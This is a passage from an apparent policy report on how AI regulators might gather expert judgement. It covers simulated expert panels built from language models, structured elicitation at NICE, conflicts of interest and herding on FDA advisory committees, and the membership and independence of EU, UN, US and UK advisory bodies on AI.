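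One substitute is a forecaster with a good record but no special knowledge of the field. Workshop participants doubted that this would work for very technical questions. Discussion is another solution, because no one person has to know everything. A software engineer can explain that the tool works from a transcript, and a police officer can explain what a transcript misses.

A regulator can also split the question so that each expert answers only the part they know. Suppose an engineer estimates that 300 of 1,000 AI-drafted police reports contain one factual error each, officers estimate that they miss 40% of these errors when they check, and prosecutors estimate that half of the missed errors matter. Together, these estimates imply that 300 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 reports would contain a missed error that matters.

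Splitting the question can make a shared bias worse, though. If all three groups guess 20% too low, the answer is about 31, or roughly half the true number. A direct estimate of the total that was also 20% too low would be 48. The regulator should ask for the total as well, and have the experts discuss any large gap between the two answers.

Murray and colleagues' method suits measurable harms that happen through a series of steps. An error that gets into a police report fits this pattern fairly well, but a gradual loss of officers' writing skills does not. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for AI risks such as bias or effects on jobs.

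### Panels of language models

Because human experts are scarce and expensive, Murray and colleagues also used a language model to play five kinds of cybersecurity expert. For the ransomware attack, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They then used simulated experts for the other eight kinds of attack, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

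Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly. Their main experiments used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer the newest models. They told a model to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy of the model summarised the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts then revised their estimates. This is closer to a Delphi survey than to a live discussion, because the simulated experts never question one another directly.

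The researchers checked the panel's estimates against published results of AI systems on three sets of hacking tests. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The correlation between the estimates and the true results was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

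These correlations are impressive, but they don't show much about whether discussion helps, because this test used only one round. The question was also unusually easy to answer from published facts. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tests.

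Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with three human panels. On the ransomware questions, the simulated and human panels agreed fairly well about probabilities but not about quantities. For the most capable AI, the human experts' median estimate was 30 criminal groups, while GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. Fritz also co-wrote the human ransomware study, so this comparison is not fully independent.

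Agreement with human experts is a weak test because experts disagree with one another. In a study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5 points.

Five roles played by one model also give much less varied answers than five people. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after they saw the summary. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. If the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, the formula given earlier implies that their average has 92% of the variance of a single answer. A regulator that experiments with simulated panels should therefore use several models from different companies and keep the answers they gave before seeing the summary.

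A real discussion can expose a misunderstanding behind the estimates. The experts' worksheet gave the share of ransomware victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The question was about the average payment among victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of Claude's five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000, but after seeing the summary it decided this was an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. In a good meeting, somebody would have asked why the estimates were so far apart. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

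This suggests that simulated panels are a good way to test a questionnaire. Running the ransomware questions through GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. If the simulated experts interpret a question in two ways, human experts may too, and the regulator can fix it before taking up their time.

### What a simulated sergeant cannot know

A language model knows only what is in its training data and what the organisers give it, and much of what makes a domain expert worth consulting is in neither. A sergeant may know that officers on the night shift sign drafts without reading them. A defence lawyer may remember errors in cases that ended in a plea, with no written ruling. Telling a model that it is a sergeant with 20 years' experience does not give it that experience. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five simulated cybersecurity specialists with five identical forecasters, the estimates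 in the malware study changed by only two or three percentage points on average.

A simulated expert can also reflect the positions that professions and companies publish. If police chiefs have mostly praised report-drafting tools in public, a simulated police chief will probably praise them too. Axon's claim of an 82% time saving may have appeared in more articles than the trial that found no saving. The simulated chief has no pension or budget to protect, but it can still repeat the views of people who do. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates depend on the training data and could be manipulated.

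Asking AI about the risks of AI is also circular. Draft One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 during the Manchester trial, so a panel of GPT models would be estimating the mistakes of an earlier GPT model and might share the weaknesses that caused them. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may trust simulated experts less than human ones, even if both forecast equally well.

### Structured elicitation in decisions about medicines

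Health agencies have more experience of asking companies for formal expert judgements. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the NHS in England should pay for. New drugs often reach NICE before anyone knows how long patients taking them will live, so someone has to estimate this. An earlier review found expert judgement of some kind in 23 of 25 company submissions.

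In 2022 NICE recommended structured protocols for collecting expert judgements. Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues, in *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, found 15 appraisals between 2022 and 2025 that referred to expert elicitation. In five, the companies had used a structured protocol, for example to estimate survival. In another five, they had relied on unstructured methods such as interviews. In the remaining five, the companies had not elicited judgements, and the independent group that reviews submissions for NICE recommended that they do so.

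One company said a structured elicitation was impossible because the disease was so rare that there were too few experts. An AI company may tell a regulator the same about a new tool, and sometimes it will be true. But IDEA can work remotely with six people, so the regulator should ask how many experts the company tried to recruit.

Greaves and colleagues also complain that companies used different protocols and combined the answers in different ways, which made submissions hard to compare. The method of combining answers can change the result: in the IDEA example above, the best guesses from the second round have an average of 55 but a median of 47.5. Because no prescriptive guidance existed, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five protocols for health decisions, including SHELF, IDEA and the classical model, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

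A company seeking NICE approval for its drug normally prepares the submission, so it pays for the elicitation. It can choose the experts, the protocol and the background material, and it has a financial interest in the answer. If an AI regulator copied this arrangement, Axon could run the elicitation on its own report-drafting tool and recruit officers from among its customers. Following every step of IDEA would not correct for how those officers were chosen.

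A regulator could avoid much of this by charging the vendor a fee and hiring the facilitator itself. If it can't afford to run the elicitation, it should at least set the protocol and the rule for combining answers in advance, approve the list of experts, and require the vendor to hand over every individual estimate from both rounds.

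## Advisory committees and what industry ties do to their votes

A regulator that doesn't want a company choosing the experts can appoint its own and have them question the company in public. The best-studied examples are the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices can go on sale. The FDA publishes transcripts of their meetings, so researchers can compare members' votes with their financial ties, and sometimes with what later happened to the drug.

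### From appointment to decision

The FDA recruits committee members by open application. In September 2026 it called for scientific experts to fill its vacancies and, separately, for consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). Some members serve for years, while others join for one meeting because they know the subject. The law requires a consumer representative, and the FDA has also appointed patient representatives since 1991 (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). An industry representative attends but can't vote.

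Before a meeting, the company and the FDA's staff each send the members a briefing document covering the clinical trials, the proposed label and the plans for monitoring the product once it is on sale (Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*). Members therefore read two accounts of the same data, and either set of figures could anchor their judgment.

The FDA also writes the questions that committee members vote on. At some meetings it has asked whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and at others whether to delay approval until a trial has finished. A member might answer those two questions differently without changing their opinion of the drug.

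Most meetings last a day. The company and the FDA's staff present their evidence, the committee members question both, and the public can speak at an open hearing. The members then discuss the questions among themselves, vote and explain their votes. The FDA makes the final decision and doesn't have to follow the vote.

Who sits on a committee affects the result, much as specialty affects ratings on medical guideline panels. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 meetings on new devices. Compared with doctors, members who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians, such as engineers and bioethicists, had about 2.4 times the odds of voting against approval. Members who had attended more meetings were also more likely to vote against, though neither pattern shows which members were right.

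### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions through November 2022. The FDA followed 88% of the votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but turned down only 67% of those they opposed.

The 67% overstates how often the FDA overrules sceptical committees, because much of the gap comes from later approvals. One year after the vote, the FDA had not approved 88% of the drugs with negative votes. Those it eventually approved typically waited almost two years, long enough for new evidence to appear. The FDA seldom asked the committee to vote again, but six drugs that lost a first vote got a second, and all six won it.

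High agreement doesn't prove that the committees change decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that members may persuade the FDA, may predict its decision, or may have been chosen to support a decision it already wanted. The FDA can also choose not to consult a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reports that the acting commissioner has since decided to restore the committees' routine use. A regulator that sets up a committee on AI should say in advance which decisions will go to it. Otherwise, the regulator may be tempted not to consult the committee when it expects an awkward answer.

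### Members with ties to the company

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest study of how financial ties relate to votes. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011 and reports its results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance that a vote favours the company divided by the chance that it doesn't. If members without ties favour the company 60% of the time, their odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise the odds to about 2.24, or a 69% chance.

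The last column of the table applies this calculation to each kind of tie, using the invented starting point of 60%. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published odds ratios and P values.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 64% |
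| Only to the company | 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 69% |
| On an advisory board for the company only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 88% |

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties. This makes sense because approving a drug helps one company that pays them and hurts another, and someone with several clients depends less on each. But the intervals for the second and third rows overlap so much that the two kinds of member may not differ. The advisory-board result is much stronger, although its interval is too wide to tell whether the effect is moderate or very large.

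The ties may not have caused these votes. A company probably invites doctors who already like its drug to join its advisory board, and they might have voted for it without being paid. But whatever the reason, if membership of that board makes a yes vote so predictable, a regulator learns little about the drug from that vote.

One member's industry tie will rarely change the outcome. Suppose ten members of an 11-member committee each have an independent 60% chance of voting yes. The eleventh decides the result only if the others split five to five, which happens 20% of the time. If an industry tie raises the eleventh member's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69%, the chance of a yes majority rises by 0.20 × 9, or about 2 percentage points. If that member sits on the company's advisory board, the chance rises by about 6 points. The effect grows if several members have ties, and the calculation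 leaves out anything they say to persuade the others.

Other studies disagree about whether there is an effect. Peter Lurie testified for CSPI (2024), an American consumer advocacy group, that his 2006 study had found a "small" relationship between some conflicts and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but were significantly less likely to do so under a broader measure.

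The broader measure may count more ties to competitors, which would give members a reason to vote no. It may also pick out the most sought-after experts, who could be harder to persuade. Cooper and Golec found that expertise was more strongly related to votes than conflicts were, and that average expertise fell sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts. Chan and Markou found that committees with more declared conflicts had wider-ranging discussions, which also suggests that some members with conflicts know things the others don't.

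Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether industry ties affect members' votes. The most reasonable reading is that a tie to one company probably makes a member somewhat more favourable to it, but whether a member has ever taken industry money predicts very little about how they vote.

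### A committee whose members sell the product

In July 2026 an FDA committee had to advise whether specialised pharmacies could make seven peptides for individual patients. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and wellness clinics sell these seven for purposes such as healing wounds and losing weight. The FDA's staff recommended against all seven, according to DLA Piper (2026).

PBS reported that at least seven of the advisers were doctors or pharmacists with financial ties to the peptide industry, including owners of clinics that sell peptides. FDA staff had raised concerns internally, according to *This Week at FDA*, a RAPS newsletter for regulatory professionals. Shortly before the meeting, the FDA added several more experts, including academics.

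The committee backed six of the seven peptides. Two passed by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*, so one member switching from yes to no would have produced a tie. Members with academic backgrounds mostly voted against, according to Fortune (2026). One pharmacy executive told the magazine that he voted yes to put the decision "back in the hands of the patient, the physician and the pharmacist". That is an opinion about who should decide, and better safety evidence would not necessarily change it.

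The advisers may sell peptides because they sincerely believe in them. But whoever chose the members had already done much to determine the result, so nobody needed to influence them after their appointment. A regulator would have the same problem if it filled a committee on report-drafting tools with police chiefs who had bought such tools.

### Public speakers and patient representatives

Financial ties predict what members of the public say at the hearings better than they predict how committee members vote. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with a financial conflict as for those without. Most speakers support the drug anyway, so the relative difference in their likelihood of support is smaller. If 75% of speakers without ties were in favour, these ratios would correspond to 90 to 95% of speakers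 with ties being in favour.

PharmaVoice, a trade publication, describes a study of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. Speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43% of them, and 82% of all testimonies supported approval. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but doesn't require it, so the true share with conflicts may be higher.

Much of the bias probably comes from who speaks at the hearings. Some FDA officials and committee members worry that the speakers are mostly patients who benefited from the drug, their carers, or doctors who ran the trials, according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. A patient who felt no benefit has less reason to travel to a hearing, and the company has no reason to pay for the trip. The committee could therefore get a misleading picture even if every speaker tells the truth.

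How much this affects votes is unclear. At the device meetings, voting members spoke only 1% of their words in question-and-answer sessions with public speakers, and in 39 of the 49 meetings they did not speak in those sessions at all. The speakers might still have influenced them, but the members did little to test what they heard.

Patient and consumer representatives vote, and their industry ties are harder to see. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. In 38% of them, at least one representative was actively involved in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. In 10.7% of meetings, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. Of the representatives who belonged to an advocacy group, about half of patient representatives and three quarters of consumer representatives held a senior role such as director or founder.

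Often nobody mentioned these links at the meeting. Members must report their interests to the FDA before each meeting, but the section of the form that covers such links is headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't explicitly mention organisations. The FDA may know about some of the links and have allowed them, but it doesn't publish that kind of permission.

The figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors when they couldn't find a list of its donors. They didn't test whether the ties affected votes. Advocacy groups may take the money because they have few other sources, and may still criticise a bad drug. But a regulator that gives a crime victims' charity a seat on its AI committee should ask whether the representative has taken money personally and whether a police technology company donates to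 the charity.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees announced their votes one after another and gave their reasons. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman called first on Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Later voters could reasonably copy earlier ones, a problem known as herding. Suppose each member's private opinion of a drug is right 80% of the time, and that good and bad drugs are equally common. The first two members vote yes, but the third privately thinks the drug is bad. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the drug is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the third member's own opinion divides them by 4. This leaves odds of 4 to 1 in favour, so the third member votes yes.

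The third member would have voted yes either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. The committee could therefore vote 11 to 0 based on two opinions. If all 11 members reasoned like this, and trusted their own opinion whenever the evidence was balanced, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 1% if they all voted at once.

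Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied 10,466 votes by members of FDA advisory committees, from before and after the agency switched to simultaneous voting. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at once. Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of votes went against what the member would otherwise have chosen. Temporary members were more easily swayed than regular ones, which matters for an AI committee that may need to bring in a police officer or a teacher for a single meeting.

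Under the new procedure, members vote at the same time by pressing electronic buttons, then say how they voted and why after the count. Chan and Markou found that the switch also changed the discussion before the vote. They used software to measure how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning, and the range was wider after the switch. Members also asked one another more questions, and their speaking time became more equal. When members can see others' votes before casting their own, they have less reason to ask for opinions during the discussion. Chan and Markou attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussions, though a committee that is already divided will probably have a broader discussion too.

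They then checked what happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved.

| What happened after approval | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Later received the FDA's strongest warning, among drugs approved without it | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The committees didn't achieve this by rejecting more drugs, because they recommended 67% before the change and 72% afterwards. But the newer drugs had been on sale for less time. After adjusting for that, the difference in warnings remained, while withdrawals were too rare to show a statistically significant difference.

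Later warnings may also have fallen because more drugs carried the strongest warning from the start. By Chan and Markou's figures, the share of approved drugs that did so rose from 39% before the change to 53% afterwards, so some dangers that would once have led to a later warning were probably on the label already. Better advice from the committees could explain this rise, but so could a more cautious FDA. Every committee switched at the same time, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict rules, so no comparison group can separate these explanations. There is good evidence that simultaneous voting makes votes more independent, but only suggestive evidence that it makes drugs safer.

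Voting in turn gives later voters more information, as *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) notes, but committee members have already had all day to share what they know. The main drawback is that the size of the majority means less. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) reports that in online communities that vote publicly in turn, later voters tended to defer to earlier ones. Large majorities therefore made choices look more carefully examined than they were, although the choices themselves seemed sound.

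Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members seated where they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If members were simply following earlier speakers, later speakers would be in the minority less often, but the analysis left out unanimous votes, where this herding would be strongest. A regulator can reduce the effect of speaking order by collecting private estimates before the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol.

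### What a yes or no leaves out

A vote does not record how sure each member is. In the device meetings, 136 members said they were confident in a device's safety but not its effectiveness, or the reverse. Of these, 43 still voted to recommend approval, and their votes counted the same as those of members with no doubts.

Members also need different amounts of evidence before they will vote yes. Newham and Midjord estimated that consumer representatives voted yes only if they were at least 67% sure that yes was the right answer, compared with 49% for patient representatives. A consumer representative and a patient representative who were both 60% sure would therefore vote differently. They would agree about the facts but not about how much risk to accept, and a regulator could not tell this from the tally alone.

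In a survey of more than 400 current and former members, 95% wanted to keep voting in reviews of medical products, according to FAS's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. A regulator can keep the vote and also ask each member for a number. For the report-drafting tool, each member could privately estimate how many reports in 1,000 will contain an error that matters, say how many would be too many, and then vote. If the committee split 6 to 5, the regulator would know from these numbers whether to look for better evidence or settle a question of values.

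### What carries over to AI

The evidence on voting procedure should apply well to committees on AI, because it is about how people behave in committees. Simultaneous voting takes almost no extra time or money, and a committee on AI could adopt it at its first meeting.

The biggest difference between a drug committee and one on AI is the evidence available to it. A drug company has to submit its clinical trials, and the FDA's staff write their own analysis of the same data. A company that sells report-drafting software to police departments has no comparable file. A committee reviewing that software would have the vendor's surveys, a trial or two that measured time spent on reports, and the members' own experience. In Newham and Midjord's model, voting in turn does the most damage when members' information is poor, so the FDA's switch to simultaneous voting probably matters even more for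 AI.

Vendors keep changing AI tools, so a committee's vote on one goes out of date sooner than a vote on a drug. The regulator could ask the committee to name the version it is judging and the kinds of update that should require another vote.

Financial ties are harder to check outside medicine. In the United States, a public database called Open Payments lists what drug and device companies pay doctors, and researchers and journalists can compare it with what a doctor discloses. There seems to be no similar national record of what AI companies pay police officers, teachers or lawyers. Votes are less closely linked to ties with several competing companies than to ties with just one, but this may not help outside medicine. In a market where most departments buy from one vendor, an expert with a tie will often have it only to that vendor.

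The drug studies also provide little evidence about how members vote when a product could compete with their own work. A doctor voting on a new heart drug seldom competes with it, but a lawyer voting on software that drafts contracts may. Pay from the vendor could push a member to vote for the product while fear of the product pushes the same member to vote against it, and nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

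Researchers can judge the advice of FDA committees by whether the products they reviewed later drew warnings or were withdrawn. Errors by AI tools may leave no such public record. A vendor can fix a faulty tool in an update without announcing what was wrong, and a defendant may never learn that software wrote the false sentence in a police report. To find out whether its committee gives good advice, an AI regulator would have to keep its own record of such errors, starting before the committee's first vote.

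## The committees that now advise governments on AI

Most of the bodies that advise governments on AI are too new to compare their advice with what happened later. It is easier to find out who sits on them and what interests members must declare. Some bar AI company employees, while others give AI companies seats. Doctors are the only one of the four professions with many seats on these bodies.

### Independent experts and stakeholders in the European Union

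The EU's AI Act provides for two advisory bodies. A scientific panel of 60 experts, who must be independent, advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. An advisory forum of 174 members represents the interests of companies, civil society groups and universities. Both began work in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

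*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. The European Commission picks members from applicants to an open call. During their two-year term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other circumstances, including those of close family, that people could reasonably think compromise them. The Commission publishes these declarations with the members' CVs.

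The ban covers current jobs and contracts, so someone who left an AI company last year can join. It doesn't explicitly cover shares, or a contract between an AI company and the institute where a member works. Members should declare such interests, and the Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks.

These rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission, which chooses the members, assigns their tasks and can dismiss them for breaking the rules. The AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat, although part of the panel's job is to warn that office about dangerous models. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare a warning on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. The panel can still issue a warning without the Commission's permission if a majority of its members vote for it.

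Most of the panel's members work in academia, and the rest come from the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission. Their listed areas of expertise include testing what models can do, cyberattacks and measuring computing power, but not medicine, law, policing or teaching. This expertise suits a panel on general-purpose models, and in October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. But the panel is poorly placed to say whether police officers will catch errors in AI-drafted reports.

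The forum could give professionals and the public a say. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum* sets out. ECNL, a European civil society group, counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, about a fifth, and argues in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that this is too few. Companies don't necessarily have a majority, because universities are also non-commercial. A registered non-profit doesn't necessarily represent the public, since trade associations often register as non-profits too. ECNL has a member on the forum and would gain influence if civil society had more seats.

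The delay in setting up the forum may have mattered more than the number of seats. The forum started nine months after applications closed, and in July 2026 it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. Meanwhile, the EU was working on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI and on changes to the AI Act itself. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that the EU discussed those changes mainly in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

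Three European standards bodies have permanent seats on the forum, alongside the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. Standards turn the law's general requirements into technical detail. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied 55% of the 143 members of the joint European committee on AI standards (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). A regulator could therefore balance the membership of its own forum and still rely on standards written by a committee drawn mostly from industry.

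### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General recommended. More than 2,600 people had applied, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so if appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees can't join, but employees of AI companies can.

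Eight of the panel's 40 members, or a fifth, work for companies, by a rough count from the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Five have jobs at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and three run smaller companies or are partners in them. The count leaves out people with past company roles, such as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a Chinese laboratory. Most of the other members are academics.

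Few members come from the four fields. Only Bilal Mateen's biography mentions being a doctor, and no member's biography mentions practising law, serving in the police or teaching in a school.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the public cannot see what the panel's members have disclosed. The panel's first report, in July 2026, listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations from members. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. One of the critics, Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

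They also argue that the report concentrates on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, with much less on the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. A list of payments would not reveal a professional interest of this kind. The emphasis may be right, but the panel did not explain how it ranked the topics, so readers can't tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the members' own interests.

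Governments could influence the panel as well. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the founding resolution left the panel's rules of procedure undefined because governments couldn't agree on them, and that governments were unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat. But the head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, which also has members from two other UN agencies. The UN responds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings don't need UN approval.

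Some governments distrusted the selection from the start. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

The UN and EU panels draw on the same research community, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, sits on both. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups.

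### An idle American committee and a council of chief executives

Congress provided for a National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in 2020 to advise the President. The Commerce Department appointed 27 experts as its first members, including people from companies, universities and non-profits. The committee also gained a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, which would be the obvious place for the federal government to ask about police reports.

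Neither body seems very active. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, announces no meetings, and readers have to email for the names of current members. NIST, which supports the committee, was still seeking nominations for both the committee and the subcommittee. But the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* entry lists the subcommittee as inactive and dates its work to 2024 only. Both sources can be right if the subcommittee still formally exists but has stopped working.

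Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports an analysis that found that the Trump administration had ended more than 100 committees that advised science agencies and made the remaining ones less open and independent.

The President does take advice on AI from another group, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) names its first 13 members, who include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. David Sacks, a co-chair, said the council would make recommendations to ensure that America wins in AI.

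Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counts one university scientist among the 13 members announced and describes nearly all the others as current or former chief executives of major technology companies. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists and two were chief executives. The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance.

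Some members' businesses also depend on one another. R&D World (2026) reports that Andreessen's firm has invested in the AI developers OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. Jacob DeWitte's nuclear company, Oklo, has a deal to power data centres for Zuckerberg's Meta. A recommendation to build more data centres would therefore help the electricity seller, its customer and the chip maker, all of whom sit on the council. These members may know a lot about how quickly the industry can grow, but no one on the council works in medicine, law, policing or schools.

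A rule against lobbyists would not exclude people with this kind of interest. In a call for nominations, NIST (2024) said that registered federal lobbyists could not serve as individuals on its committees, including NAIAC. The chief executive of a company that hires lobbyists could still serve under such a rule.

### Doctors on the health committees

Health regulators consult domain experts much more. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee advises on AI and other digital technology in medicine. According to the FDA's *Roster of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, its nine voting members are five physicians, a psychologist, a computer scientist, a specialist in how people work with machines, and a consumer representative with a background in medical data.

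According to the FDA, its commissioner or someone acting for the commissioner selects the committee's members, and the agency adds temporary members to suit each topic. Companies can send a representative, and the FDA's *Panel Roster* (2024) lists a data science director at the device maker Medtronic in that role. The FDA's charter for the committee does not require a meeting every year, and the committee closes after two years unless the agency renews it.

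A roster doesn't reliably show members' interests because people change jobs. The online roster lists the psychologist, Jessica Jackson, as the founder and chief executive of a therapy company. The FDA's *Panel Roster* (2025), for a meeting that November, lists Jackson as a vice president of the charity Mental Health America. The online roster also still includes the two terms due to end in July 2026 and shows no vacancies.

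The UK's commission on AI in healthcare has 12 members. At least four are doctors, three of whom practise in the NHS. One member, Neil Lawrence, is a Cambridge professor and also chief scientist at the company Trent AI. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes each member's main roles but includes no declarations of interest.

Most of the outside organisations take part through four working groups. The MHRA's March 2026 list has 31 organisations in each of the health systems and technology groups. The health systems group includes hospitals, universities, the Royal College of Radiologists, the Royal College of GPs and the regulators of doctors and nurses. The technology group consists almost entirely of companies, investors, their advisers and trade associations, including Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft AI and Palantir. Alphabet has three places, through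 Google, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs.

One of the first subjects on the commission's agenda was AI scribes for consultations. Heidi AI, which sells such software, is in the technology group. The health group's interests are harder to see because the list gives only each member's primary organisation. A hospital doctor who also advises an AI company would be listed only under the hospital. A regulator that copies this arrangement should publish each member's name and all of their roles.

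| Body | Members | Current jobs at AI companies | People from the four fields | Declarations of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 | Barred | Not among the listed areas of expertise | Published |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | 5 at large companies, 3 with roles at smaller ones | 1 trained physician | Required, but not in the first report |
| FDA digital health committee | 9 | None on the roster | 5 physicians and 1 psychologist | Members report to the FDA before meetings |
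| UK healthcare commission | 12 | 1, at Trent AI | At least 4 doctors | None on its web page |

### Lawyers, teachers and police officers

Lawyers, teachers and police officers have fewer standing public committees on AI, so a regulator will often turn to their professional bodies. The American Bar Association, the largest voluntary organisation of American lawyers, set up a task force on law and AI in 2023. The association's ethics committee issued an opinion on generative AI the following year, concluding that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, even if AI has made the work much faster.

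That opinion goes against lawyers' immediate financial interest, so professional bodies don't always favour their members. But it is about lawyers' own use of AI. A harder test of a professional body's impartiality would be whether software may give legal advice without a lawyer, because the whole profession could lose work.

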